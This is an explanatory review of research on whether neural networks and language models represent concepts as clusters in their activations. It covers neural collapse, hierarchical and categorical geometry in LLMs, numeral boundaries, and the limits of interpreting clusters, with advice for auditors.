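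Yang and colleagues also prove, for a simple network, that hidden subclasses can stay apart. Their data come from four well-separated clouds of points, two for each label. After training, two points from the same cloud are much closer together than two points from different clouds with the same label. The proof requires far more input dimensions than examples. With the paper's example settings, 1,000 training points would require more than two billion dimensions. The proof also covers only an early part of training, while the activations are still small, so it helps explain how the finer structure forms but not why it lasts.

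Labels can also be too fine. Yang and colleagues split each class of CIFAR-10 at random into two labels. Early in training, the activations formed ten clusters, which matched the real classes. Later they formed 20, because the network had memorised which images belonged to which half. The two halves of a class still remained somewhat closer to each other than to the rest. An auditor who counted clusters at the end of training would find twice as many as there are real classes.

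### What stronger separation costs

Few networks in ordinary use are trained until they collapse, but some training methods separate classes more strongly than others. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine of them on ImageNet, training eight networks with each. Their measure of class separation is

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images)

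where the distances are cosine distances in the last hidden layer. Ordinary cross-entropy gave an R² of 0.349, so two images of the same class were on average 65 per cent as far apart as two images chosen from the whole dataset. The other eight methods all gave higher values, up to 0.845 for squared error. Seven of those eight also improved accuracy on ImageNet, by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points.

Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the same activations to recognise other categories, such as dishes, birds and car models. The more strongly a method had separated the ImageNet classes, the worse these classifiers generally performed, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy on car models was 60.3 per cent for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 15.3 per cent for those trained with squared error.

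The nine methods differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied one setting, the temperature, within a single method. This method scores each class by a cosine and divides the score by the temperature. A higher temperature brings the scores closer together, so the network has to separate the classes further to reach the same confidence.

| Temperature | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Class separation (R²) | Accuracy on car models (%) |
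|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 45.1 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy on ImageNet stays the same while accuracy on car models falls by 19 points. Someone who measured only the network's accuracy on its own task would not notice that it had lost the finer distinctions, or at least made them much harder to read.

The loss is mostly in the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared activations across networks and found consistent differences between the training methods only in the final third of the network. When they retrained all the layers on the new tasks instead of freezing them, every method averaged between 85.1 and 86.4 per cent accuracy.

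Strong separation can also help when the new task uses the old classes. It generally hurt performance on every dataset except one of cat and dog breeds, and 25 of that dataset's 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the output layer and trained a new one on the same 1,000 classes using a limited number of images, the networks with greater separation did better. They describe such networks as overfitted to the classes rather than to the individual training images.

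Hui and colleagues found a similar drawback when they retrained whole networks. They first taught networks a two-way distinction, such as odd and even digits, and then retrained copies saved at different stages to recognise the individual digits. The more collapsed a copy was, the less accurate it was after retraining. They got the same result with animals and objects. However, the more collapsed copies had also trained for longer on the first task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of collapse from that of long training.

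### Where an auditor should look

Suppose a company trained a network to sort customers' messages into complaints, orders and questions, and an auditor searches its last hidden layer for clusters. If she finds three compact groups, she has probably rediscovered the company's labels, which she could have read in the documentation. Networks also form tight clusters around random labels, so the groups don't show that the network has learned what makes a message a complaint. To learn something new, she should compare the clusters with the training labels and concentrate on any that don't match.

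A distinction that nobody labelled, such as whether a message comes from an inspector, is more likely to appear as small variation within one of the three groups. A plot of all the messages would hide it, because the distances between the groups would set the plot's scale. She can look for it by taking one group at a time, subtracting its mean and enlarging what remains. She should also examine earlier layers, where the training labels have had less effect on the distances, and use messages from outside the training data.

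## Do concepts cluster in models given no category labels?

Networks often group related inputs even without category labels. Because members of a category tend to share properties, a network learning to predict those properties reduces its error fastest by first treating the members alike. In language models, the evidence is stronger for directions and flat boundaries than for compact clusters. One well-known geometric result also appears in random data.

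### Two animals and two plants

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed networks that learn facts such as "a canary can fly". The input identifies an item and the output lists its properties, with no output for categories such as "animal" or "bird". The networks have one hidden layer and are linear, meaning each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, which makes the course of learning simple enough to calculate.

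Their main example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly fuller version, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The two animals share two of their three properties, as do the two plants, while an animal and a plant share only one.

A method called singular value decomposition splits this table of facts into patterns and gives each a strength, which reflects how much of the table it accounts for. We can calculate the squared strengths by counting properties. For the pattern common to all four items, the squared strength is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For the pattern that separates animals from plants, the last two numbers change sign, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose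 each have a squared strength of 3 − 2 = 1.

If the weights start out tiny and random, a network with a hidden layer learns a pattern of strength *s* in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength and τ sets the unit of time. Without a hidden layer, the time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on *s*. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are as follows.

| Pattern | Strength | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
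|---|---|---|---|
| All four items alike | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The hidden layer matters because the change in each set of weights is proportional to the other set. A pattern's growth therefore speeds up once it begins, and the network learns strong patterns well before weak ones. It learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the data. Saxe and colleagues call this progressive differentiation. An earlier nonlinear network, trained on a larger set of animals and plants, went through the same stages.

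The hidden activations follow the same order. At time 2.5, the canary is 0.51 from the salmon and 1.21 from the oak. By the end of training, those distances are 1.41 and 1.65. The animal and plant clusters are therefore clearest partway through training and blur as the network learns what distinguishes their members. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in a classifier trained on merged image classes, where classes with the same label drew closer together late in training. The results differ because the first task requires predicting flying and swimming, so the network has to keep the canary and the salmon distinct.

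The temporary clusters also affect the network's answers. After the network learns the first two patterns but before it learns the third, its output for "the salmon can fly" is 0.5, halfway between no and yes. The error disappears once the network separates the two animals.

Not every category forms in this way. For categories hidden among irrelevant items and properties, Saxe and colleagues define a coherence

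C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

Here K_o of the N_o items belong to the category, and K_f of the N_f properties are typical of it. Members have each typical property with probability *p*, and the background probability is *q*. If the coherence C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it, but with 30 items the coherence falls to 0.95. The exact threshold applies only to this simple model, but the example illustrates why a rare category with few distinctive properties may leave no cluster for an auditor to find.

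### Colour categories in an object classifier

A network can also form categories that its labels don't mention. De Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, tested a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They replaced its output layer with a new one for sorting colours and left the other weights unchanged. They trained the new layer on pictures of a single coloured word, with colours from a few narrow bands spaced evenly around the hue circle. They then tested colours from the whole circle and recorded where the network's answer switched from one band to the next.

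One such test would reveal little, because any classifier has to switch labels at some hue. De Vries and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure many times with slightly shifted training bands, using four to nine bands. If the hidden activations change evenly with hue, each border should lie about midway between two bands and move with them. If the activations change abruptly at certain hues, the borders should stay at those hues. Researchers had used the same logic in 1971 to show that pigeons sort colours into categories.

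Most colour borders stayed in place when the bands moved. There were seven or eight borders around the circle, and a peak-finding program identified seven. De Vries and colleagues compared the pattern with two simulations. It overlapped by 74 per cent with the simulation in which the borders were fixed and by 48 per cent with the one in which they moved with the bands. The results differed significantly from both simulations, so the network's colours were largely but not purely categorical.

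Larger networks of the same family had similar borders, and so did the original network when it couldn't use brightness as a clue. The most informative control was a network trained on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. Some of its borders were also stable, but they didn't divide the hues in a human-like way. The colours in the photographs therefore don't fully explain the object network's borders, so the object task must have contributed. When ten people did a similar matching task, their borders largely agreed with the object network's.

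This network had category labels for objects, but not for colours. People chose the object names, so human colour distinctions could have entered indirectly, through the names of objects that differ mainly in colour. Fixed borders are also evidence of stretching, not gaps, because hues run continuously around the colour circle.

### Every next token is a class

In their main phase of training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or word fragment. This is a form of classification, even though it seems to involve no labels. Each token in the vocabulary is a class, and its members are the contexts it follows. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) used these classes to test whether language models also undergo neural collapse, in which each class shrinks towards a point.

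Conditions in language models are unfavourable for neural collapse. An exact simplex allows at most one more class than the layer has dimensions, and the models in the study had 29,233 tokens as classes but at most 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens are also far more common than others. Developers rarely train language models for more than a few passes through the data, so training usually stops long before the point at which image classifiers collapse.

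One context can also have several correct continuations. More than half of the sequences in Wu and Papyan's training data begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those cases. These identical openings produce identical activations, which can't converge to both the comma's class mean and a different class mean for another token. Even the best possible model has an average loss of at least 0.56 at this point, because the opening doesn't determine the next token.

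Wu and Papyan trained some 230 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters and varied in width, depth and length of training. For each pair of tokens, the researchers measured the spread within the two classes relative to the distance between their means:

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖⁴)

where σ² is the average squared distance of a class's activations from its mean μ. The measure fell sharply in larger models and with more training. However, the fourth power makes it depend on scale, and doubling every activation would cut it to a quarter. The class means did grow longer in wider and longer-trained models, so some of the fall may reflect larger activations rather than tighter classes.

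The other signs of collapse were mixed. As the models grew, the class means spread more evenly around the space, but the angles between them became less equal, perhaps because some pairs of tokens remained entangled. The output weights for a token didn't become aligned with its class mean, but choosing the token with the nearest class mean increasingly gave the same answer as the model's output layer.

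Better models showed more of these properties, but size and training might improve both performance and these properties. To check, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the random order of the data. Across the copies, the evenness of the class means and the agreement with the nearest-mean rule each accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in validation loss, the error on text not used in training. Compression within classes accounted for only 19 per cent, with a p-value of 0.0485, which is weak evidence because they tested seven properties.

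Even complete collapse would cluster contexts by their next token rather than by topic. For example, "The dog chased the" and "She was allergic to her" might both precede "cat". To study concepts such as animals, many researchers have instead examined the vectors that a model stores for each token. These are the embedding, which represents the token at the input, and the unembedding, the weights that the output layer uses to score it. Some models use the same vector for both.

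Token embeddings in GPT-2, an early language model, have recognisable neighbourhoods. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nearest neighbours of "Nissan" included Mazda, Hyundai and Toyota, and those of "police" included cops and officers. The researchers also counted how many principal components covered 95 per cent of the variance among each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. The number "56" needed 508 components and "Nissan" needed 599, while the meaningless fragment "oit" needed 635. Random vectors needed 605 on average.

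Lee and colleagues judged the neighbourhoods by eye, and the count is only loosely related to meaning. "Pharma", for example, has clearly medical neighbours but a count of 613, above the random average. But the neighbourhoods aren't accidents of one training run, because models of different sizes from the same family usually placed tokens in similar positions relative to one another. Gemma 2 was an exception.

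### Categories as polytopes

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a more precise account of how such categories are arranged. It starts from the way a language model turns its last hidden activations into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Here λ(x) is the activation vector for the context *x*, γ(y) is the unembedding of token *y*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Earlier work had represented contrasts, such as male and female, as directions. But many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, so Park and colleagues gave each such concept its own vector, whose length matters as well as its direction. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value. Two values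 give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron.

In their account of hierarchies, changing the activations to move the context from "bird" towards "fish" should change which kind of animal the model is likely to mention, but not how likely it is to mention an animal at all. The difference between a broad concept and a narrower one should therefore be at right angles to the broad concept. For example, let animal be (2, 0, 0), bird (2, 1, 0), fish (2, −1, 0) and owl (2, 1, 1). Multiplying either bird or fish by animal, term by term, and adding the results gives 4, so the sum can be used to detect animals but not to distinguish among them. Bird minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to animal, and owl minus bird is (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to bird.

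Angles between vectors depend on the coordinates, so Park and colleagues first subtracted the average from the unembeddings and rescaled the space so that the variance was equal in every direction. They then estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes English words into categories and subcategories. In both Gemma and Llama 3, the differences between the vectors for narrower and broader concepts were close to perpendicular to the vectors for the broader ones.

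Neither part of this account requires clusters. Four points form a tetrahedron whether or not the words each point represents lie close together. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes another geometry for hierarchies that also doesn't require clusters. It represents a concept as a half-space, all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and uses projections to determine whether one concept includes another.

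### Random words pass similar tests

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that both of Park and colleagues' findings are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They give a proof and obtain similar results from random data.

The objection to polytopes is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any four points form a tetrahedron, whether they stand for four kinds of animal or four random lists of words.

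The right angles need a short calculation. Suppose every word has a random vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are at right angles, as random vectors in a wide layer very nearly are. Call any 100 words the broad concept and any 10 of those 100 the narrow one, and represent each concept by the average of its words. Let *p* be the broad average and *w* the narrow one. Each of the 10 words contributes to both averages, so

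w·p = 10 / (10 × 100) = 1/100 and p·p = 100 / (100 × 100) = 1/100

So (w − p)·p = 0, and the difference is at right angles to the broad concept even though the words have nothing in common. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than an average, so this only illustrates how nested lists alone can produce right angles.

A common control pairs each narrow concept with a wrong broad one, chosen at random, and checks whether the right angles disappear, but it would miss the problem. In the random example the right angles do disappear, because the narrow list no longer lies inside the broad one, and the cosine between w − p and *p* becomes about −0.30. The correct pairs would then seem special even though the data are pure noise. A better control keeps the nested lists and fills them with random words.

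Distances may still distinguish real categories from random ones. In a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an online post about the same objection, a reader described repeating the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets also formed simplices, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal words. We would expect this if animal words resemble each other. The average of 50 random vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.14, because the vectors mostly cancel. If each pair instead has a cosine of 0.2, the average has a length of 0.46. The reader's test was informal, but it is a reason to measure how much the members of a category have in common rather than whether they form a particular shape.

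### Word statistics as the source

Hierarchical structure could be real and still require no special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near one another. For two words *i* and *j*, they calculate

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

where P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the words and P_ij is the frequency with which they occur together. M is 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so three times as often. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. "Tree" and "plant", for example, occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

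These numbers largely determine the vectors in word2vec, an older method that learns a single vector for each word from its neighbours in text. Nava and Wyart prove that if M is positive and falls with distance on a regular branching tree, the direction of greatest variation depends only on how general a word is. The next direction separates the broadest branches, and later ones separate finer branches.

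The smallest example has seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The fitted curve for M is 1.967 e^(−1.235d), where *d* is the number of steps. With this curve, the direction that separates plants from animals has a strength of about 2.7, and the directions that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees have strengths of about 1.8 each. The broad distinction is stronger, as it was for the canary and the salmon, but here that results from how people write rather than from a list of each item's properties.

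Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. They compared the main directions predicted by the theory with those in word2vec and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a small language model. In both, the match was much closer with the correct words than with the words shuffled among the vectors. Shuffling changes neither the set of vectors nor the shape of the tree, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the difference. This partly answers Golechha and colleagues' objection.

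Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. As in Gemma, the narrower concepts differed from the broader ones in nearly perpendicular directions. They conclude that the right angles need not reflect a mechanism devoted to hierarchies. Their control for this test paired concepts with the wrong parents, so it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that nested lists produce right angles on their own.

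The theory applies directly to word2vec and only by analogy to Gemma. It leaves out words with several meanings, and it describes stored vectors rather than activations that change with the context. An auditor should still take it seriously, because words that people mention together, such as "doctor" and "hospital", can lie close together without belonging to one category. Their closeness doesn't show that the model uses them as a group.

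Co-occurrence probably doesn't fully explain how models arrange concepts once words appear in sentences. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared activations across 23 language models and found that the models arranged concepts in similar ways. They report that co-occurrence statistics can't fully account for this similarity, and that the similarity collapsed when they scrambled the context. However, they were explaining why models resemble one another, not why hierarchies have a particular shape.

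Hu and colleagues also measured how the representations of about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed, for example from a neutral mention of a word to a mention of its sensory properties. The words moved in different directions, the most common of which accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. Two words could therefore be close together in one prompt and further apart in another, so an auditor should look for the same cluster in several contexts.

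### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The name "Babe Ruth" takes more than one token, so stored vectors can't represent him as a baseball player. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, therefore studied activations in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. Their hierarchies covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and they used only facts the models already got right.

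For each level of each kind of hierarchy, the researchers used a linear map to approximate how the model computes a broader concept from a narrower one. In the unfinished sentence "Osaka is part of", for example, the map takes the activations for "Osaka" to those for "Japan". They inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan", then checked whether the activations for a new place lay furthest along the direction of the correct country. To make the test harder, they trained the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

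They also tested whether the directions affected the output. They subtracted the correct answer's direction from the activations, added a different answer's direction, and counted how often the model then preferred the new answer. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. The simpler method defines a concept's direction as the average activation of its members.

| Hierarchy | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, average | Answer changed, linear map | Answer changed, average |
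|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The average did badly on both tests, which suggests that the concepts don't form compact, well-separated clusters. If they did, the direction of a concept's mean should usually identify its members. The linear map recovers the hierarchy, so the activations contain that information, but it doesn't seem to dominate their positions. Sakata and colleagues found it concentrated in about 150 to 250 of the full layer's several thousand dimensions. Differences in the remaining dimensions could easily hide the hierarchy from an auditor who measured ordinary distances.

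Sakata and colleagues found clusters when they plotted the concept directions. For example, directions for African places grouped together, apart from those for Asian places. But the researchers used the labelled hierarchy to pick out the relevant dimensions, so the plot doesn't show that a search without labels would find the same groups.

Maps trained on one kind of hierarchy could often identify the correct parents in another, but the directions rarely changed the model's answers there. In Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, the maps identified the correct parents of organisms 80 per cent of the time on a separate set of examples common to all four models, but changing the model's activations succeeded only 12 per cent of the time.

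### Comparison with human categories

Human categories are graded. A sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people recognise it as a bird more quickly. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, this gradation arises from shared properties. Each learned distinction is an axis in the hidden layer, and an item lies further along it if it has more of the category's properties. A sparrow therefore lies near the end of the axis that separates birds from fish, and a penguin nearer the middle. The item furthest along the axis needn't be the one closest to the class mean, so these two reasonable measures of typicality can rank items differently.

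Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how language models group words with the categories people use. The models' clusters broadly matched the human categories but captured typicality less well. For example, a model could correctly group sparrows and penguins as birds but miss that people see sparrows as more typical. Shani and colleagues relate this to a trade-off between compression and meaning. A person who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only a "big scary dog near kids", which drops detail but keeps what matters. The researchers caution that their measures are a proxy and don't cover every aspect of human abstraction.

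Models match human judgements more closely on scales than on categories. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. For each of 32 scales, they used ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible, to build a direction in a middle layer of two Llama models. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 depending on the scale.

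The scales also overlapped. If the 32 directions had been at right angles, any three would have accounted for about 9 per cent of their variance. The first three principal components accounted for more than 45 per cent in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activations along one scale, the model's ratings of that word on similar scales changed as well. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" would also tend to make the model rate it as softer. A direction that an auditor finds for "safe" and "dangerous" could therefore partly track "good" and "bad".

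## Does a cluster show that the model has the concept?

A cluster alone doesn't show that a model has the concept. It suggests that the model represents some category, but often doesn't show which one, or whether the model uses that category. Cacioli's work on numerals is a good test case because Cacioli measured the geometry of six language models, questioned the models about the category, and changed the activations of one of them.

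### A jump between 9 and 10

The six models came from five families and had 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Cacioli registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. In every layer of the main analysis, for every model, predicted distances with a boundary at 10 fitted better than purely logarithmic ones. The same happened at 100, where the improvement was several times larger. At 15, where the written form doesn't change, adding a boundary made the fit worse.

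The jump is clearest between neighbouring numbers. Depending on the model, the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbours. At 15, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

Cacioli also compared two regressions to estimate how much the boundary contributes to the distances overall. The first predicted the distances from the logarithms alone. The second added a variable that is 1 for pairs on opposite sides of 10 and 0 for all other pairs. This variable explained a further 5 to 27 per cent of the variance, averaged over layers.

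| Model | Further variance explained by crossing 10 | Tokens for 9 and for 10 | Answers when asked "one digit or two digits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 1 and 1 | Shift gradually, never reach an even split |
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 6.7% | 1 and 1 | Unusable |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 1 and 2 | Switch at 11 or 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5% | 2 and 3 | Depend on the order of the options |
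| Gemma 2 9B | 17.4% | 1 and 2 | Switch at 10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.7% | 2 and 3 | Stay at an even split |

The significance tests for this regression overstate the evidence, because the 136 distances come from only 17 numbers and each number contributes to 16 of them. Still, the agreement across models and the result at 15 make it unlikely that the jump is a fluke.

The evidence about temperature is weaker. Cacioli looked for a boundary between cold and hot, at about 22 °C, in a series from −20 to 100 °C. Adding this boundary made the fit worse in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069, and Cacioli concludes that a category in language isn't enough to produce a jump when the written form stays the same. But a false boundary at 43 °C, in a series from 35 to 51 °C, also made the fit worse, by 0.054 to 0.065. In four of the six models, the false boundary worsened the fit more than the hot/cold one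 did, so these models may have a slight hot/cold effect. The two series differ too much for a firm comparison. The wider one also contains minus signs and a three-digit number, which could hide a modest boundary at 22 °C.

### Why some models failed the naming task

Only Gemma and Qwen switched their answers from "one digit" to "two digits" near the boundary. Cacioli infers that a model can have categorical geometry without being able to report the category. But the multiple-choice format may explain why some of the other models didn't switch.

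Cacioli presented the two answers as options A and B, in both orders, and averaged the probabilities. If a model always picks option A, the average is 0.5 for every number, whatever information about digits its activations contain. Mistral came close to this.

A weaker bias can also hide a real signal. Suppose a model's preference for option A adds 8 to the log odds of whichever answer is listed there, and the number adds 1 to the log odds of the correct answer. For a two-digit number, the log odds of "two digits" are then 9 when it is option A and −7 when it is option B. These are probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0009, and their average, 0.5004, looks like guessing. Averaging the log odds instead gives 1, or a probability of 0.73.

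Phi performed at chance even when asked which of two numbers is larger, so its failure is weak evidence about digits in particular. The base version of Llama had no training in following instructions. The best evidence for Cacioli's inference therefore comes from the ordinary Llama model, which got at least 99.9 per cent of the size comparisons right in a similar two-option format. But a preference for the words "one digit" could have kept its answers from splitting evenly, and reversing the order of the options doesn't remove that preference. An open question, such as how many digits 12 has, would be a fairer test.

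### How numbers are written

Cacioli attributes the jump mainly to the way numbers are written. Another control supports this by showing that order alone accounts for little of the jump. Cacioli replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", and gave the models the words' order in an introductory text. A boundary at the position of 10 then improved the fit by only 0.004 to 0.017, compared with 0.023 to 0.087 for real numerals.

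The number of tokens can't fully explain the jump. Llama uses one token each for 9 and 10, and its activations still show it. Extra tokens may contribute at 10, since the two Llama models have the smallest effects there. But Llama's token count doesn't change at 100 either, and the boundary improved the fit for Llama more than for Mistral, Gemma or Qwen.

Llama is also a hard case for the view that the input format imposes the structure. The network receives only an arbitrary ID number for each token, which doesn't indicate that "10" is longer than "9". If its activations reflect length, it must have learned this from the contexts in which the tokens occur. Those contexts differ in other ways too. For example, many newspapers spell out numbers below ten and use numerals from 10 onwards.

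Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, give independent evidence that written form matters. They had language models judge how similar pairs of whole numbers are. A combination of numerical distance and edit distance captured the judgements, and the same combination appeared in the models' internal representations. Edit distance is the fewest characters you have to replace, add or delete to turn one string into another. It is 1 from 8 to 9, 2 from 9 to 10, and 3 from 99 to 100, which matches the order of Cacioli's effects. Providing context reduced the influence of written form but didn't eliminate it.

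Edit distance and the digit boundary are hard to tell apart in Cacioli's data. Among the numbers from 4 to 20, pairs on opposite sides of 10 usually differ by two edits and pairs on the same side by one, a pattern that holds for 121 of the 136 pairs. The exceptions could separate the two explanations. For example, 5 is one edit away from 15 but two from 14, so 5 should lie closer to 15 than its size suggests if edit distance explains the data, but not if only the number of digits does.

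### Many concepts fit the same examples

Räz uses a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege to explain why examples can't settle which concept a network has. A concept's meaning is more than its extension, the set of things it applies to, and examples give only part of that set.

Among ordinary numerals between 4 and 20, those that stand for at least 10 are also the ones with two digits and two characters. Adding more sentences with the same numerals can't separate these properties, but writing the numbers in other ways can.

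| Written form | Value of at least 10 | At least two digits | At least two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 07 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | No | No | Yes |
| ten | Yes | No | Yes |

For instance, if the activations for "07" clustered with those for two-digit numbers and the activations for "ten" did not, the cluster would reflect the number of written digits rather than the size of the number.

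A researcher can also choose the best explanation from a list that doesn't include the right one. Räz takes this "bad lot" argument from Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, and applies it to a method that matches units in image networks with a fixed list of concepts. The argument also applies to Cacioli's work on numerals, which compared five predicted sets of distances, none of them based on edit distance. The best match could therefore be a stand-in for an explanation that wasn't on the list.

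Räz recommends combining methods, which need to be likely to fail for different reasons. One example is TCAV together with a method that generates an artificial image that strongly activates a unit. If both point to the same concept, auditors should be more confident, though the result still depends on how good each method is. As a richer test of meaning, Räz also suggests checking whether the network represents some of the relations between "cat" and other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network can cluster cat pictures without representing any of those relations.

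### Large clusters and important ones

A cluster's size is a poor guide to its importance, even if an auditor identifies the cluster correctly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each property determined one output, and the networks learned both perfectly, including on new lists.

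*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, reports that in the activations just before the output, the easy property explains over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. For a property that half the inputs have, the variance explained is a quarter of the squared distance between the two group means. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that the groups for the easy property are about 3.2 times as far apart as those for the hard one.

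An auditor who plotted the first two principal components would see two clean clusters, both defined by the easy property. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy property but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Training on more easy properties pushed the hard one into even later components. t-SNE did somewhat better with one easy property, but it also obscured the hard property once there were enough easy ones.

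Part of the imbalance arises because properties that a network learns early tend to take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Most of the rest arises because a network can compute a complex property through different intermediate steps, which spreads the relevant activity over directions that no single yes-or-no label captures. Properties present in 10 per cent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half, even though the networks learned both.

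The bias isn't universal. Residual networks trained on pictures of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With moderate dropout, some training methods slightly favoured the hard property. An auditor therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming the smaller signal is the more complex one.

Cacioli's results suggest a similar mismatch in language models. Crossing 10 explained the most variance in Phi, but Phi's confidence was no higher for comparisons that crossed 10 than for others. Llama's confidence was clearly higher for comparisons that crossed 10, even though crossing 10 explained the least variance in that model. The contrast is only suggestive because Phi could hardly do the comparison task.

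The extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a system can compute with information that no simple analysis of its internal states would reveal. It is too slow for many practical uses, and nobody should expect ordinary networks to work this way. But it proves that auditors can't rule out a concept just because they find no cluster for it.

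### The same outputs from different networks

Good behaviour doesn't show that a model has the concept either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every input. Users of the website Picbreeder bred the first network over many generations by choosing the images they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it to reproduce the picture.

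The skull is roughly symmetrical. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides didn't become symmetrical until the output layer. Changing one weight in the bred network made the mouth open or close smoothly, while changing weights in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. A test of the outputs alone could not have distinguished the networks, although only the bred network seems to have anything like a concept of symmetry.

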